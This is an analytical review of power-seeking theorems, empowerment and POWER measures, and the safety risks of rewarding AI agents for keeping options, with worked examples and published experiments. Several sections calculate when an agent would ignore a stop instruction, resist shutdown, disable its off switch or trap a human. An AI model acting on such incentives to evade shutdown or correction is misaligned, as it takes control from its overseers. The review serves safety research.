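Tarsney answers the charge of triviality by arguing that agents will make sacrifices to gain power. Suppose that an agent can achieve its favourite outcome with probability 0.6 now, or 0.9 from a stronger position, and that every other outcome is worth nothing to it. To reach the stronger position, it would accept up to a one-in-three chance of losing everything. He also argues that survival, information and, with more idealisation, all-purpose resources widen the range of lotteries available to an agent. This recovers some of the items that Gallow's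 analysis left out.

But Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/4, leaving each of the others at 1/12. An agent that dislikes only one outcome prefers the first position, where it can avoid that outcome with certainty rather than with probability 11/12. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers the second, where it can get that outcome with probability 1/4 rather than 1/9. We can't predict which position agents will tend to choose without knowing which kind of agent is more common.

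This matters less when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, because the ability to bring about almost any outcome is useful for almost any goal. Tarsney expects instrumental convergence to predict much less in a world of many competing powers, where trying to take control is risky and requires sacrifices.

### From more options to disempowering people

The most detailed criticism is *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), by the philosopher David Thorstad. He argues that the theorems don't support the claim that matters for catastrophic risk, that many agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Most people find money useful, but few would rob a bank to get it, because they also care about other things. Thorstad also reports Gallow's point that disempowering humans might reduce an agent's options, since it could leave fewer agents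 to interact with.

Tarsney largely accepts this gap. He says the argument for catastrophe also needs the premises that intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals, that designers can't reliably train out a tendency to seek power before release, and that the agent has superhuman abilities. He doesn't defend those premises. He also points out that one agent's power need not reduce another's. If a group is ordering a pizza and everyone will go along with any suggestion, each person has complete control over the toppings. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't defer to one another.

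One of Thorstad's objections replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of connected states that the agent can never leave and where it only does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything outside, so the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going in. Designers could then neutralise a dangerous agent by telling it about Dreamland. Anyone who replies that a sensible agent would see all these states as much the same must accept that counting states is not a reliable guide to behaviour, which also undermines the argument that agents will avoid shutdown.

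A defender can answer that trained agents care about features of the world, such as where objects are, and that these features vary among the states outside Dreamland but not among those inside. This is a plausible reason to expect an agent to stay out. But it replaces a count of states with a claim about what agents value, and the original theorems were supposed to work without such a claim.

### Whether permutations tell us about real agents

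Thorstad also objects that an agent acts on the values it has, not on permutations of them. He describes an agent in the eight-state world that values shutdown at 3 and nothing else above 2. Many permutations of these values would make it avoid shutdown, but that matters only if its training could easily have produced one of them. He compares the agent to a person who would help an old lady across the street. If the values this person places on helping and robbing her were swapped, the person would rob her, but it doesn't follow that the person nearly became a robber.

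Krakovna and Kramar's theorem answers part of this objection because it permutes only rewards that training left open, but it still assumes that training chooses among them at random. An earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024), argues that assuming so little about designers leaves out the judgment they apply. It also cites evidence that language models reproduce many human moral judgments, and reports that GPT-4o refused in conversation to give people tumours to speed up cancer research. That exchange is weak evidence about behaviour, since a model can give the right answer when asked and still act differently during a task.

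Tarsney replies that even a 50 per cent chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be cause for concern, so the exact proportion matters little. This reply is persuasive if designers know that little about the agent's goals. He leaves open whether they will, because alignment may turn out to be easier than many researchers fear.

Some objections concern modelling agents as maximisers. Thorstad finds it odd to use simple reinforcement learning to model a machine clever enough to overpower humanity. Tarsney assumes that agents maximise expected utility but doubts the arguments that every sufficiently capable agent must be a maximiser, citing criticism of them by the philosophers Elliott Thornley and Adam Bales. This objection has less force against the results on retargetability, which also cover procedures that don't maximise anything. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism,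 Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's version of instrumental convergence needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. The formal models define this in terms of expected reward or utility, though a real agent's goals may not fit that measure.

Which goals training produces, and how those goals rank situations that training never covered, is therefore an open empirical question. If the rankings are close to random, the counting results make shutdown avoidance likely in worlds that meet the theorems' conditions. If a willingness to be switched off reliably carries over from training to those situations, the number of permutations that favour resistance doesn't matter.

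## Where empowerment and POWER agree and differ

Empowerment and POWER both score a state by what an agent could do from there. Empowerment measures how many outcomes the agent can reliably choose among, while POWER measures how good the best of them would be, averaged over many reward functions. Unlike empowerment, POWER therefore needs a probability distribution over reward functions.

### Choosing one of N absorbing states

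The following comparison is a calculation from the two definitions, not a published result. Suppose an agent can move in one step to any of N absorbing states. Every action has one certain outcome, so the agent's empowerment is ln N.

For POWER, let each state's reward be an independent random number between 0 and 1. The agent moves to the absorbing state with the highest reward, M, and collects M at every later step:

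V*(s) = R(s) + γM + γ²M + … = R(s) + γM/(1 − γ)

Subtracting R(s) from the optimal value and multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ gives M, the largest of the N rewards, so POWER is the average value of M. The probability that all N rewards are below x is xᴺ, so this average is N/(N + 1), whatever the discount rate.

The last column of the table uses exponentially distributed rewards instead of uniform ones. These rewards have a mean of 1 and no upper limit, and the expected value of the largest of N is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N, or roughly ln N + 0.58.

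| Options (N) | Empowerment, ln N | POWER, uniform rewards | Average best reward, exponential rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.500 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.667 | 1.50 |
| 10 | 2.30 | 0.909 | 2.93 |
| 100 | 4.61 | 0.990 | 5.19 |
| 200 | 5.30 | 0.995 | 5.88 |

All three columns rise with N. Going from 100 options to 200 adds 0.69 nats of empowerment, as any doubling does, but only about 0.005 of POWER, because the best of 100 uniform rewards is already close to the maximum of 1. With exponential rewards, the same doubling adds 0.69 to the average best reward. Turner and colleagues define POWER only for bounded rewards, and exponential rewards have no upper limit, but capping them at 20 would satisfy the definition and leave the table unchanged. How much POWER rises with more options therefore depends on the assumed goals, particularly on whether an added option could be much better than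 the existing ones.

The difference affects how much risk is worth taking for more options. Suppose an agent with 100 options can gamble on getting 200, but will be left with only one if it loses. If its reward is empowerment, it should accept up to a 13 per cent chance of losing. If its reward is POWER, the limit is 1 per cent when POWER is calculated with uniformly distributed rewards and 14 per cent with exponentially distributed ones.

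An agent that already knows its goal may gain nothing when its options grow from 100 to 200, because in half of all cases the best option is among the original 100.

### Information and value

High empowerment guarantees some value in worlds with finitely many states. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji and colleagues consider an agent that has a set of skills, is given a randomly drawn reward function and picks the best skill for it. They prove that the agent's average reward is at least about half the mutual information, in nats, between skills and outcomes. The theorem assumes that rewards are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and, in the simplest version, variance equal to the number of states.

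This guarantee is loose when there are many options. With 100 outcomes that the agent can reach with certainty, it gives a minimum of 2.3, while the actual average is about 25. A lower bound also can't show which of two states is better, and Ji and colleagues give an example in which the state with less empowerment has the higher average reward. From the first state, the agent can reach either of two outcomes with certainty. From the second, it can aim for any of three outcomes, but it reaches the one it chose only 77 per cent of the time and otherwise gets one of the other two. Empowerment is 0.69 nats in the first state and 0.39 in the second, yet the average reward is about 0.80 in the first and 0.95 in the second.

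The reversal in that example depends on the larger variance of the rewards in the world with three outcomes. If rewards are uniform between 0 and 1 in both worlds, POWER is almost equal, at 0.667 in the first state and 0.663 in the second. But if the agent in the second state hits its target 80 per cent of the time, POWER is again higher there, at 0.675, while empowerment is still higher in the first state, at 0.69 nats compared with 0.46. Compared with having three reliable options, missing the target one time in five reduces empowerment by more than half, from 1.10 nats to 0.46, but reduces POWER only from 0.75 to 0.675.

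Empowerment can also be high when no option is better than another. Suppose an agent can reach 100 states that always have the same reward, although nobody knows in advance what it will be. The agent's empowerment is still 4.61 nats, but it gains nothing by choosing among them. If the distribution of reward functions reflects that the states are equally good, POWER is 0.5, the same as with a single option.

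### Two counterexamples to empowerment

Turner and colleagues argue that POWER captures control over the future better than empowerment does, partly because the standard definition of empowerment needs an arbitrary horizon. In one of their examples, empowerment depends on whether the number of steps is odd or even, so it never converges as the horizon grows.

For example, a hypothetical lift goes from the lobby to any of three floors, and from each floor only back to the lobby. A passenger in the lobby has an empowerment of ln 3 ≈ 1.10 nats for an odd number of steps and zero for an even number. POWER does not alternate in this way. With uniform rewards, the lobby's POWER is (3/4 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), which approaches 0.625 as γ approaches 1.

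Their other counterexample compares two states that have the same empowerment at every horizon, although one gives the agent more control over its path. Similarly, suppose a restaurant offers two starters and two desserts. The set menu pairs each starter with a particular dessert, while à la carte diners choose the two courses separately. Either way, a diner has two possible starters and two possible desserts, so empowerment is ln 2 at both steps. But only the à la carte diner can always have both their favourite starter and favourite dessert. If the dessert lasts forever, as an absorbing state would, and γ = 0.5, POWER is 0.667 à la carte and 0.617 with the set menu. The gap closes as γ approaches 1, because the starter's weight in POWER approaches zero.

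The eight-state world contains a similar pair. R1 has more POWER than L1 because the agent can stay in R2 but has to leave L2 at once. Empowerment is ln 2 in both R1 and L1, because two states are reachable from each at every horizon.

Turner and colleagues suggest that measuring the channel capacity from policies to whole trajectories might repair empowerment. The policies would be stationary, so the agent would always take the same action in the same state. This limits the number of trajectories in a deterministic world, even over unlimited time. For example, an agent starting in cell 2 of the corridor has four possible trajectories. It can end in Off, end in Goal, or move back and forth forever on one side or the other.

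The repair handles both counterexamples. The lift has three trajectories from the lobby, so its empowerment is always ln 3. The à la carte menu has four trajectories and the set menu has two, so their empowerments are ln 4 and ln 2.

The repaired measure still differs from POWER because it counts trajectories that no goal requires. From R1, the agent can stay, move to R2 and stay there, or alternate between them. The measure counts all three trajectories, which gives a value of ln 3. But alternating is never better than both of the others, so it adds nothing to POWER.

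In the recent paper *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji and colleagues adopt part of this repair by measuring the capacity from closed-loop policies to a single state observed at a random time. The random time removes the odd-even problem and can also distinguish R1 from L1. With γ = 0.9 and the version of the formula in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, R1 has an empowerment of 0.53 nats and L1 has 0.21 nats. But the two menus still have equal empowerment, because a single observation shows either the starter or the dessert, not which combination the diner chose.

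### Reversible moves and forks

The two measures also treat reversible moves differently. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can move between two states in one step each way, and all rewards are between 0 and 1, the states' POWER differs by at most 1 − γ. With γ = 0.99, the POWER of two cells ten reversible steps apart can differ by at most 0.1. A patient agent loses little by starting far from the best part of a room, because it can walk there.

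Empowerment can vary much more than POWER when the horizon is short. In the ten-by-ten maze, five-step empowerment differs by up to 1.4 nats between cells, even though the agent can undo every move. Empowerment becomes as flat as POWER only when the horizon is long enough for the agent to reach every cell.

Empowerment and POWER agree more often at forks where the agent can't turn back. Where Turner and colleagues' average-reward theorem applies, the branch with the larger set of places to stay tends to have more POWER and to be the better choice. In a deterministic world, long-horizon empowerment is also higher on that branch if the agent can reach more states there. Turner and colleagues consider such forks reasonably common in environments with irreversible actions.

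### When seeking POWER is a detour

Even if power helps with most goals, the action that leads to more POWER can be optimal for only a minority of reward functions. Turner and colleagues show this with an example that has uniform rewards and γ = 1. One action leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and is optimal for 1/3 of reward functions. The other leads to a state with POWER 2/3 and is optimal for the remaining 2/3 of reward functions.

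The same numbers arise in an invented building where an agent can go from the lobby to a lounge or straight to a landing. In the lounge, it can stay indefinitely or continue to the landing, where it must enter one of two rooms and stay there forever. An agent in the lounge has three places where it can stay, the lounge itself and the two rooms, so the lounge's POWER is 3/4. An agent on the landing has only the two rooms, so the landing's POWER is 2/3.

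The lounge and the two rooms are equally likely to have the highest reward. The agent should go to the lounge if the reward is highest there, but if it is highest in one of the rooms, going through the lounge only delays the agent by a step. Going straight to the landing is therefore better for two-thirds of reward functions.

POWER gives the opposite result because it averages the size of the gains, whereas counting reward functions gives every case the same weight, however small the difference. When the lounge is the best place, access to it raises the long-run reward by 0.25 per step on average. When a room is best, the detour delays the agent by one step, which has almost no effect on a long-run average.

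An agent that didn't yet know its goal would be right to choose the lounge, but it usually has no reason to go there once it knows its goal. If it is rewarded for having options, however, it goes there whether or not its task calls for it, and stays. Its two-step empowerment is ln 4 ≈ 1.39 nats in the lounge, compared with 0.69 on the landing and zero in either room. A reward equal to POWER would also keep it in the lounge.

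A better measure couldn't avoid every such disagreement, because Tarsney's proof against complete rankings by power applies to any measure that gives every state a number.

In his example with ten outcomes, the two measures even rank two positions in opposite orders. In the first position the agent can rule out one outcome, and in the second it can make one outcome more likely. Empowerment is higher in the first (0.105 nats against 0.092), while POWER with uniform rewards is higher in the second (0.568 against 0.545).

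### Predicting an agent rewarded for empowerment

The power-seeking theorems count reward functions, so they can't show what an agent with one particular reward function will do. Turner and colleagues write that their results apply to individual reward functions, but in that case the results concern all the permutations of the function. Thorstad objects that the function itself may be among the minority of permutations that don't favor power-seeking.

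The corridor shows the difference. An empowerment reward with a one-step horizon gives the agent ln 2 in each of the three middle cells and zero in Off and Goal. There are ten ways to distribute these five rewards among the cells. Suppose the agent starts in cell 1 and maximises its average reward.

| Result for the agent | Number of arrangements |
|---|---|
| Off is strictly the best place to end up | 1 |
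| Somewhere else is strictly better than Off | 4 |
| Off ties with somewhere else | 5 |

The theorem about shutdown describes this count. The actual empowerment reward is one of the ten arrangements, and working out its effect directly shows that the agent avoids both Off and Goal.

The same reasoning works in any world, without symmetry or permutations. Empowerment is never negative, and it is zero in an absorbing state such as shutdown. So for an agent that maximises the sum of its future empowerment, shutting down is never better than a course of action that avoids all absorbing states, and it is strictly worse if that course of action leads to any positive empowerment. This holds at every discount rate, whereas Turner and colleagues prove their result about shutdown only for average reward.

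The prediction assumes that the agent maximises its true expected empowerment. A planner with a wrong model of shutdown may fail to do so, and a policy trained on empowerment may instead learn a substitute goal, such as collecting objects, that matched the reward during training. Even an agent that does maximise its true expected empowerment may accept a higher risk of shutdown in exchange for more influence if every available path carries some risk.

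Thorstad's objections to the theorems are weak against an empowerment reward, which specifies the goal, so the prediction of power-seeking doesn't rely on counting permutations. The similarity of the states in his Dreamland matters only if the reward's sensors can't tell them apart. If Dreamland has 1,000 distinguishable states, each reachable from every other in one step, one-step empowerment there is 6.91 nats, compared with 1.61 on ordinary floor. The agent would enter Dreamland unless it could find more influence outside.

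The theorems remain relevant to agents whose designers did not ask for power-seeking. In his dissertation, Turner (2022) argues that because most possible goals conflict with ours, an agent would very probably resist correction. His argument needs an assumption about which goals agents are likely to have, which isn't needed to predict that an empowerment maximiser will avoid shutdown.

An agent could also come to value power for its own sake without being given a bonus for it. Turner's *Intrinsic power seeking* suggests that training on tasks might produce this preference alongside any instrumental reasons for seeking power. A commenter replied that the distinction between intrinsic and instrumental reasons makes no difference, since saving resources without a specific plan is a useful habit for an agent that faces unpredictable tasks. It does make a difference in the building example, where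 an agent that knows its task is in one of the rooms has no instrumental reason to stop in the lounge, but would still have a reason to stop there if it valued options for themselves.

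## Does rewarding options directly add risk?

An option-value bonus turns part of what safety researchers fear into a goal. Whether it adds risk depends on how an agent with the bonus compares with the same agent without it. The argument that it does has four premises:

1. The bonus, or a preference that it trained into the agent, is still present when people use the agent.
2. The options it counts include staying switched on, holding resources and having access to places or systems.
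3. When the agent gains options, people can lose theirs.
4. The bonus is large enough to outweigh the agent's task or an instruction to stop.

All four premises have to hold for the same agent. The evidence comes from games and simulators, and each premise needs a further step before it applies to a deployed system.

| Premise | Evidence from games and simulators | What remains extrapolation |
|---|---|---|
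| 1 | Some agents kept a bonus throughout training; some explorers passed on only data and a world model | A preference for options survives later training on a task |
| 2 | Agents avoided lava and enemies, and collected materials | An agent would resist an operator, or acquire money and passwords |
| 3 | A stronger agent held down a weaker one | An agent would do the same to people, who can respond |
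| 4 | A planner stopped short of its goal to keep its options | An agent would ignore a person's instruction to stop |

### Whether the bonus reaches the deployed agent

A permanent bonus makes the first premise true by design. Developers could remove the bonus from a planner by deleting the term, but a trained policy would behave as before until they retrained it.

The best objection is that many designers use empowerment only for exploration and leave the task to a separate policy that never receives the bonus. Keller and colleagues even reset the task policy, its critic and its reward predictor before their agents practised a new task, keeping only the world model and the stored experience. A world model built this way may contain a lot of information about how to gain influence, but the task policy is rewarded for using it only when that helps with the task.

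This protection disappears if developers keep the explorer's policy and train it further on the task, as they might do to save practice time. Task training would then correct the preference for options only where it reduces task reward. For example, a delivery robot that learned during exploration to pick up every key it passed may keep doing so if carrying keys doesn't slow its deliveries. Keller and colleagues' design rules this situation out, so their results can't show how often it would occur.

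### Staying on, resources and access

An empowerment reward by definition favors staying switched on, because a switched-off agent can't affect anything. This matters for safety because switching an agent off is people's fallback when it has misunderstood its task. According to Turner and colleagues, many alignment researchers expect most advanced agents to have an incentive to resist deactivation.

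The simulated agents protected themselves from lava, falls and skeletons, but none of their worlds contained an operator with an off switch. To resist an operator, an agent would have to predict what that person was about to do and have some way of preventing it. The reward gives agents a motive both to avoid hazards and to resist an operator, but the experiments tested only hazard avoidance, which is the simpler skill.

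A short horizon looks like a safeguard. Suppose an agent measures empowerment five steps ahead and always moves to the neighbouring state with the highest value. If someone is going to switch it off in 20 steps, none of the values it compares reflects this, so the agent does nothing to prevent the shutdown.

But many agents add up their rewards over a long future, and then a short measurement horizon gives little protection. With an empowerment of ln 5 ≈ 1.61 nats at every step and Dreamer's discount factor of 0.997, an agent that stays on forever collects a discounted total of 1.61/0.003 ≈ 536 nats. It would lose all of that if it were permanently shut down now, even if each empowerment value covers only a single step. A pause of 100 steps would lose it only about 139 nats, so an agent that expects people to switch it back on has much less reason to resist.

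Designers can also restrict which variables the bonus counts. This removes the direct reward for controlling everything else, but the agent may still need other things to earn the bonus. Ji and colleagues left health out of the reward in Crafter, and their agents learned to survive anyway. A warehouse robot might earn a bonus only for the number of places to which it could move a crate. The robot would earn nothing just for holding a master key, but the key would let it move the crate into more rooms. The key would not help if the bonus counted only the positions the robot's arm could reach in the next second. The robot would still lose that bonus if someone switched it off, so narrow variables are a better safeguard against collecting resources than against avoiding shutdown.

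### When the agent's gain is someone else's loss

In their 2013 review, Salge and colleagues describe some situations in which an agent maximising its own empowerment can gain only at another's expense, and others in which all such agents end up with high empowerment. As an example of the second kind, they describe simulations by Philippe Capdepuy in which each agent could sense how many others were in each direction. The agents evolved to form structures, which gave all of them more varied surroundings to move through.

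*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* shows both outcomes in one system. An elastic tendon joins the tips of two pendulums, each with its own motor. Each agent maximises its control over its own pendulum's angle, and neither agent's reward includes a term for the other's options. When one motor is much stronger, that pendulum tends to swing upright and stay there, while the tendon holds the weaker one back. When the motors are about equally strong, both pendulums can stand upright together. Each then generally has less empowerment than a dominant pendulum, partly because the dominant one has a stronger motor.

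In the same paper's simulated flock, 125 agents shared a space without this kind of conflict. Their average empowerment stayed well above that of an ordinary flock, in which each member aligns with its neighbours and gradually loses its freedom to turn.

#### Contested positions in a maze

In *Instrumental convergence*, a post on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, Harris and simonsdsuo (2022) measured how much two agents' options conflict when neither earns a bonus for having options. One agent stood for a human and the other for a powerful AI. The researchers drew many random pairs of goals, with the human's goal unrelated to the AI's. The human learned the best behaviour for each of its goals in a fixed environment. The researchers then froze that behaviour and let the AI learn the best response to it, to model an AI that learns much faster than people do.

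An agent's POWER in this setting is the value it can expect from a given pair of positions, averaged over the goals. The researchers computed it for every pair of positions in a maze with 31 open cells, then correlated the human's POWER with the AI's. A negative correlation means that pairs of positions that are good for one tend to be bad for the other.

| Discount factor | Agents can share a cell | Agents can't share a cell |
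|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (short-sighted) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| 0.99 (far-sighted) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

When short-sighted agents couldn't share a cell, both lost POWER by standing next to each other, so they shared an interest in staying apart. Far-sighted agents' interests conflicted more. The AI's POWER was highest where it could trap the human in a dead-end corridor. Harris and simonsdsuo noticed informally that this advantage appeared rather suddenly once the discount factor rose above about 0.9.

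A correlation doesn't measure how much either side loses. In one comparison, with short-sighted agents that could share a cell, the human's POWER was 4 per cent lower with the AI at a junction (0.653) than with the AI in a corridor (0.680).

The negative correlations also rely on an assumption, stated in a footnote, that each agent's reward depends on where both agents are. Whenever the AI moves, the human therefore faces a new set of rewards. If each agent's reward depended only on its own cell and the agents could pass through each other, each agent's POWER would depend only on its own position, and the correlation over all pairs of positions would be exactly zero. The conflict measured in the left-hand column therefore comes from the choice of rewards.

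The trap in the corridor is better evidence, because it is a physical obstacle that would harm the human under many kinds of goals. But an AI that didn't care where the human was would have much less reason to stand guard there. Harris and simonsdsuo describe their results as existence proofs based on anecdotal examples. They also gave the human no chance to adapt to the AI, which real people would have.

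#### Game characters that reduce a player's options

Some agents do have a reason to take options away from others, because their designers gave them one. Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius (2018), in *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean*, built an opponent for a dungeon game that chooses the action with the highest weighted sum of three terms:

score = 0.5 · own empowerment − 0.5 · player's empowerment + 0.1 · influence over what the player senses

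Each term looks three steps ahead, and the last one keeps the opponent close to the player. On a platform surrounded by lava, the opponent blocked the player's movements. Once it could push, it pushed the player into the lava and blocked the way back. The researchers then let it heal the player, an ability games usually reserve for allies. It still pushed the player into the lava, then healed the player enough to prevent death but not enough to let the player return to the platform. When the researchers lowered the weight on the opponent's own empowerment, it let the player die.

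An ordinary empowerment bonus has no equivalent of the term that penalises the player's options, so most of this cruelty doesn't carry over. But the opponent healed the player because it could still control a living player, and an agent with an ordinary bonus may value people in a similar way if its sensors register them. It may value them as things its actions can affect, without valuing their freedom.

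In another test, the platform had a tile that restored health. When the opponent was close to death, it took the tile and pushed the player off if necessary. Its own need for health would explain this even without the hostile term, but Guckelsberger and colleagues didn't test the opponent without that term. They also picked the scenarios to bring out varied behaviour, and described it without counting how often each behaviour occurred.

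So whether the third premise holds depends on what the agent and the people around it both need. An agent takes something from others when it reserves a scarce meeting room, but not when it reads a public web page.

### The bonus against an instruction to stop

An agent that can either finish its task or wait may wait forever if each step of waiting earns a bonus of only a hundredth of the task reward. It faces the same choice when told to stop. Suppose it gets a reward of 1 for obeying, after which it is off for good, and a bonus of 0.01 per step for as long as it ignores the instruction and stays on. With a discount factor of 0.997, continuing is worth 0.01/0.003 ≈ 3.33, so the agent does better by ignoring the instruction. This is true even if it has only a one-in-three chance of staying on.

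Making the bonus smaller can help. In this example, the agent does better by obeying if the bonus is below 0.003 per step. But the size of an empowerment bonus depends on the agent's situation as well as on its weight. With a weight of 0.001, an agent that can reach five states expects about 0.54 from continuing, so it obeys. If it can reach 100 states, it expects about 1.54 and doesn't obey. A weight that is safe in a small test environment may be too large in a richer one, although the bonus grows only logarithmically with the number of reachable states.

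Potential-based shaping avoids the problem, provided the potential is zero when the agent shuts down. Real agents may also not follow this calculation. They may fail to notice that ignoring the instruction would bring more reward, or they may have learned in training to obey without weighing rewards. The planner that stopped at the entrance of a tunnel shows that a bonus can keep an agent from completing its task in a simulator, but no one had told that planner to stop, so the example doesn't show that a bonus makes an agent ignore such an instruction.

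### Would the agent seek options anyway?

Defenders of an explicit bonus can reply that it adds little risk, since a capable agent will already try to keep running and hold resources to complete its task. Turner and colleagues point out that avoiding death in an Atari game helps an agent whether it is rewarded for finishing the game or for curiosity.

The stopping example shows when this reply works. The agent again gets a reward of 1 for obeying, but now it may also have a task that gives it reward for as long as it runs.

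| Task reward per step if the agent continues | Value of continuing without a bonus | Value of continuing with a bonus of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (task finished) | 0: obeys | 3.33: continues |
| 0.002 | 0.67: obeys | 4.00: continues |
| 0.01 | 3.33: continues | 6.67: continues |

In the last row, the agent would continue for the task alone, so the bonus doesn't change its behavior. But the bonus makes the problem harder to fix, because obeying would have to be worth more than 6.67 instead of 3.33. In the first two rows, the agent continues only because of the bonus. The bonus adds the most risk where the task gives the agent the least reason to seek options, which includes every task that can be finished.

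The reply therefore depends on ordinary agents having a strong instrumental tendency to seek power, which Tarsney defends in part and Thorstad disputes. If Thorstad is right, ordinary agents are a safer baseline, and explicitly rewarding options makes a larger difference to risk.

Agents can reduce people's options even without a bonus for options. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) put a user, a bystander and an AI assistant on small grids with movable boxes. One kind of assistant maximised the user's empowerment, and another inferred the user's goal and helped with it. The researchers generated 100 layouts for each of four levels of assistant ability. They counted the bystander as disempowered if it had less influence than it would have with an assistant that acted at random.

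This happened in 27 to 56 per cent of layouts with the empowerment objective and in 49 to 96 per cent with goal inference. The difference was statistically clear only for the two more capable kinds of assistant, which could move any box from a distance. The 96 per cent figure is for assistants that could also freeze the bystander for three steps. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant froze bystanders because they got in the user's way.

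Neither assistant was rewarded for its own options, so the experiment doesn't measure whether such a reward would add risk. It does show that other people can lose empowerment even when the objective doesn't include it.

### Does an ideal agent already maximise empowerment?

An explicit bonus for empowerment would be redundant if the best possible agent maximised empowerment whatever its task. Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) argue for a claim of this kind in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*. They start from AIXI, an idealised agent defined by Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every computable environment, gives more weight to those that fit its experience, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. No real computer could run it. Self-AIXI, a variant from 2023, learns to predict its own future actions and uses those predictions to evaluate each choice, without searching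 through every plan.

Hayashi and Takahashi focus on the gap between Self-AIXI's predictions of its own actions and the optimal policy. They identify this gap with the error of the decoder in the lower bound on empowerment, which gives

variational empowerment = mutual information − prediction gap

As Self-AIXI learns, the gap between its behaviour and the optimal policy shrinks to zero. Hayashi and Takahashi conclude that variational empowerment reaches its maximum, and that a universal agent would seek power for this reason as well as for reward.

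The conclusion depends on treating a smaller gap as more influence, but closing the gap only makes the estimate equal to the mutual information, which can be zero. In the corridor's Off cell, an agent could predict its own actions perfectly and still have no influence, and nothing in the equation moves it to a better cell. To connect a smaller gap with more influence, Hayashi and Takahashi add that maximising reward often requires states with more control. This is the usual instrumental argument, and it has exceptions, such as the corridor agent that is rewarded for entering Goal.

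Identifying the policy with the decoder is also problematic because a policy gives the probability of an action before its result is known, while a decoder gives the probability afterwards. An agent in cell 2 that chooses by tossing a coin moves Right with probability 0.5, but anyone who then sees it in cell 3 knows that it moved Right. If the two probabilities were always equal, a single action's result would reveal nothing about the action, and the mutual information between them would be zero.

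Hayashi and Takahashi cause the opposite problem by defining the outcome as the agent's whole history, including its actions. The outcome then always reveals what the agent did, even in Off, so the measure rewards random behaviour even when that behaviour has no effect.

The abstract describes the prediction gap as an established term of Self-AIXI, but in the paper's equations the original agent gives this term zero weight. The paper contains no experiments, and its argument doesn't establish that ideal agents maximise empowerment.

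Hayashi and Takahashi make a stronger case with a simpler example. Two regions offer the same short-term reward, but one gives the agent more control. An agent that cares only about that reward may be indifferent between them, while one with an empowerment bonus goes where it has more control. Here the bonus does add power-seeking, because the task itself provides no reason for it.

### A term that designers can inspect

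Developers know where an explicit bonus is, which gives it an advantage over a tendency that an agent picks up in training. They can read its weight and see which variables it counts. With a planner, they can compute each decision with and without the bonus. If the two choices differ, the bonus caused the difference. Developers have no comparable way to switch off a preference spread through the weights of a neural network.

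Developers can also cap the bonus, but the cap has to apply to the total. In the stopping example, a cap of 0.01 per step still lets the agent collect 3.33 by continuing. A total cap of 0.5 keeps the bonus below the reward of 1 for obeying, however long the agent runs. Even then, an agent with an ongoing task might still continue for the sake of the task.

These controls work best on planners. An explicit bonus also adds to whatever preference for options the agent has learned from the task, and that preference remains after developers delete the bonus.

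## Rewarding human options, or limiting the agent's own

An agent rewarded for its own options has a motive to keep them when people want it to stop. One line of research instead penalizes the agent for changing what it can achieve, and another rewards it for increasing what people can achieve.

### A penalty on the agent's own reach

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed a penalty called attainable utility preservation (AUP). It is meant for agents whose designers may have specified the wrong reward. Designers can correct the mistake, but the correction is useless if a factory robot has already broken the equipment. Since the agent doesn't know the correct reward, it preserves its ability to earn a set of auxiliary rewards, which designers can generate at random:

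penalty(s, a) = Σ over i of | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing) |

AUP reward = R(s, a) − λ · penalty(s, a) / Σ over i of Qᵢ(s, do nothing)

Qᵢ(s, a) is the most auxiliary reward i the agent could collect after taking action a in state s, R is the task reward, and λ sets how cautious the agent is. Finishing a task usually ends the episode, which removes all the agent's auxiliary abilities, so the penalty for finishing is exactly λ. An agent with λ above 1 will therefore never finish a task whose reward is 1.

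The penalty is the same for gains in ability as for losses. If only losses were penalized, an agent that people were about to switch off could resist without penalty, because resisting would leave it more able than doing nothing and being switched off.

Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, describes tests in five gridworlds. The agent could do harm by irreversibly pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off switch, returning a rescued vase to the conveyor belt that would destroy it, or stopping a pallet on its way to someone.

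| Agent | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Full AUP | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| AUP without a world model | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| AUP, counting only losses | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| AUP, compared with the starting state | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes | Fails |
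| AUP, compared with never having acted | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes |

The agents used 30 random auxiliary rewards, though five were enough to avoid side effects. The dissertation also applies the penalty to larger worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, where it didn't reduce performance on the task.

The off-switch test shows why the world model matters. The agent shuts down after two steps unless it disables the switch. Qᵢ is calculated on the assumption that the agent behaves as well as possible after its first action, so an agent that does nothing once could still disable the switch on its next move. If the auxiliary reward is 1 for every step the agent stays on, and the discount factor is the dissertation's 0.996, disabling the switch immediately appears to change the agent's prospects by only 1, although staying on is worth 250 more than shutting down. Full AUP uses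 a perfect model to simulate doing nothing for several steps in a row, so the simulation includes the shutdown. An agent whose model left out the shutdown, or didn't look far enough ahead, would miss most of the penalty.

### Resources the agent could take anyway

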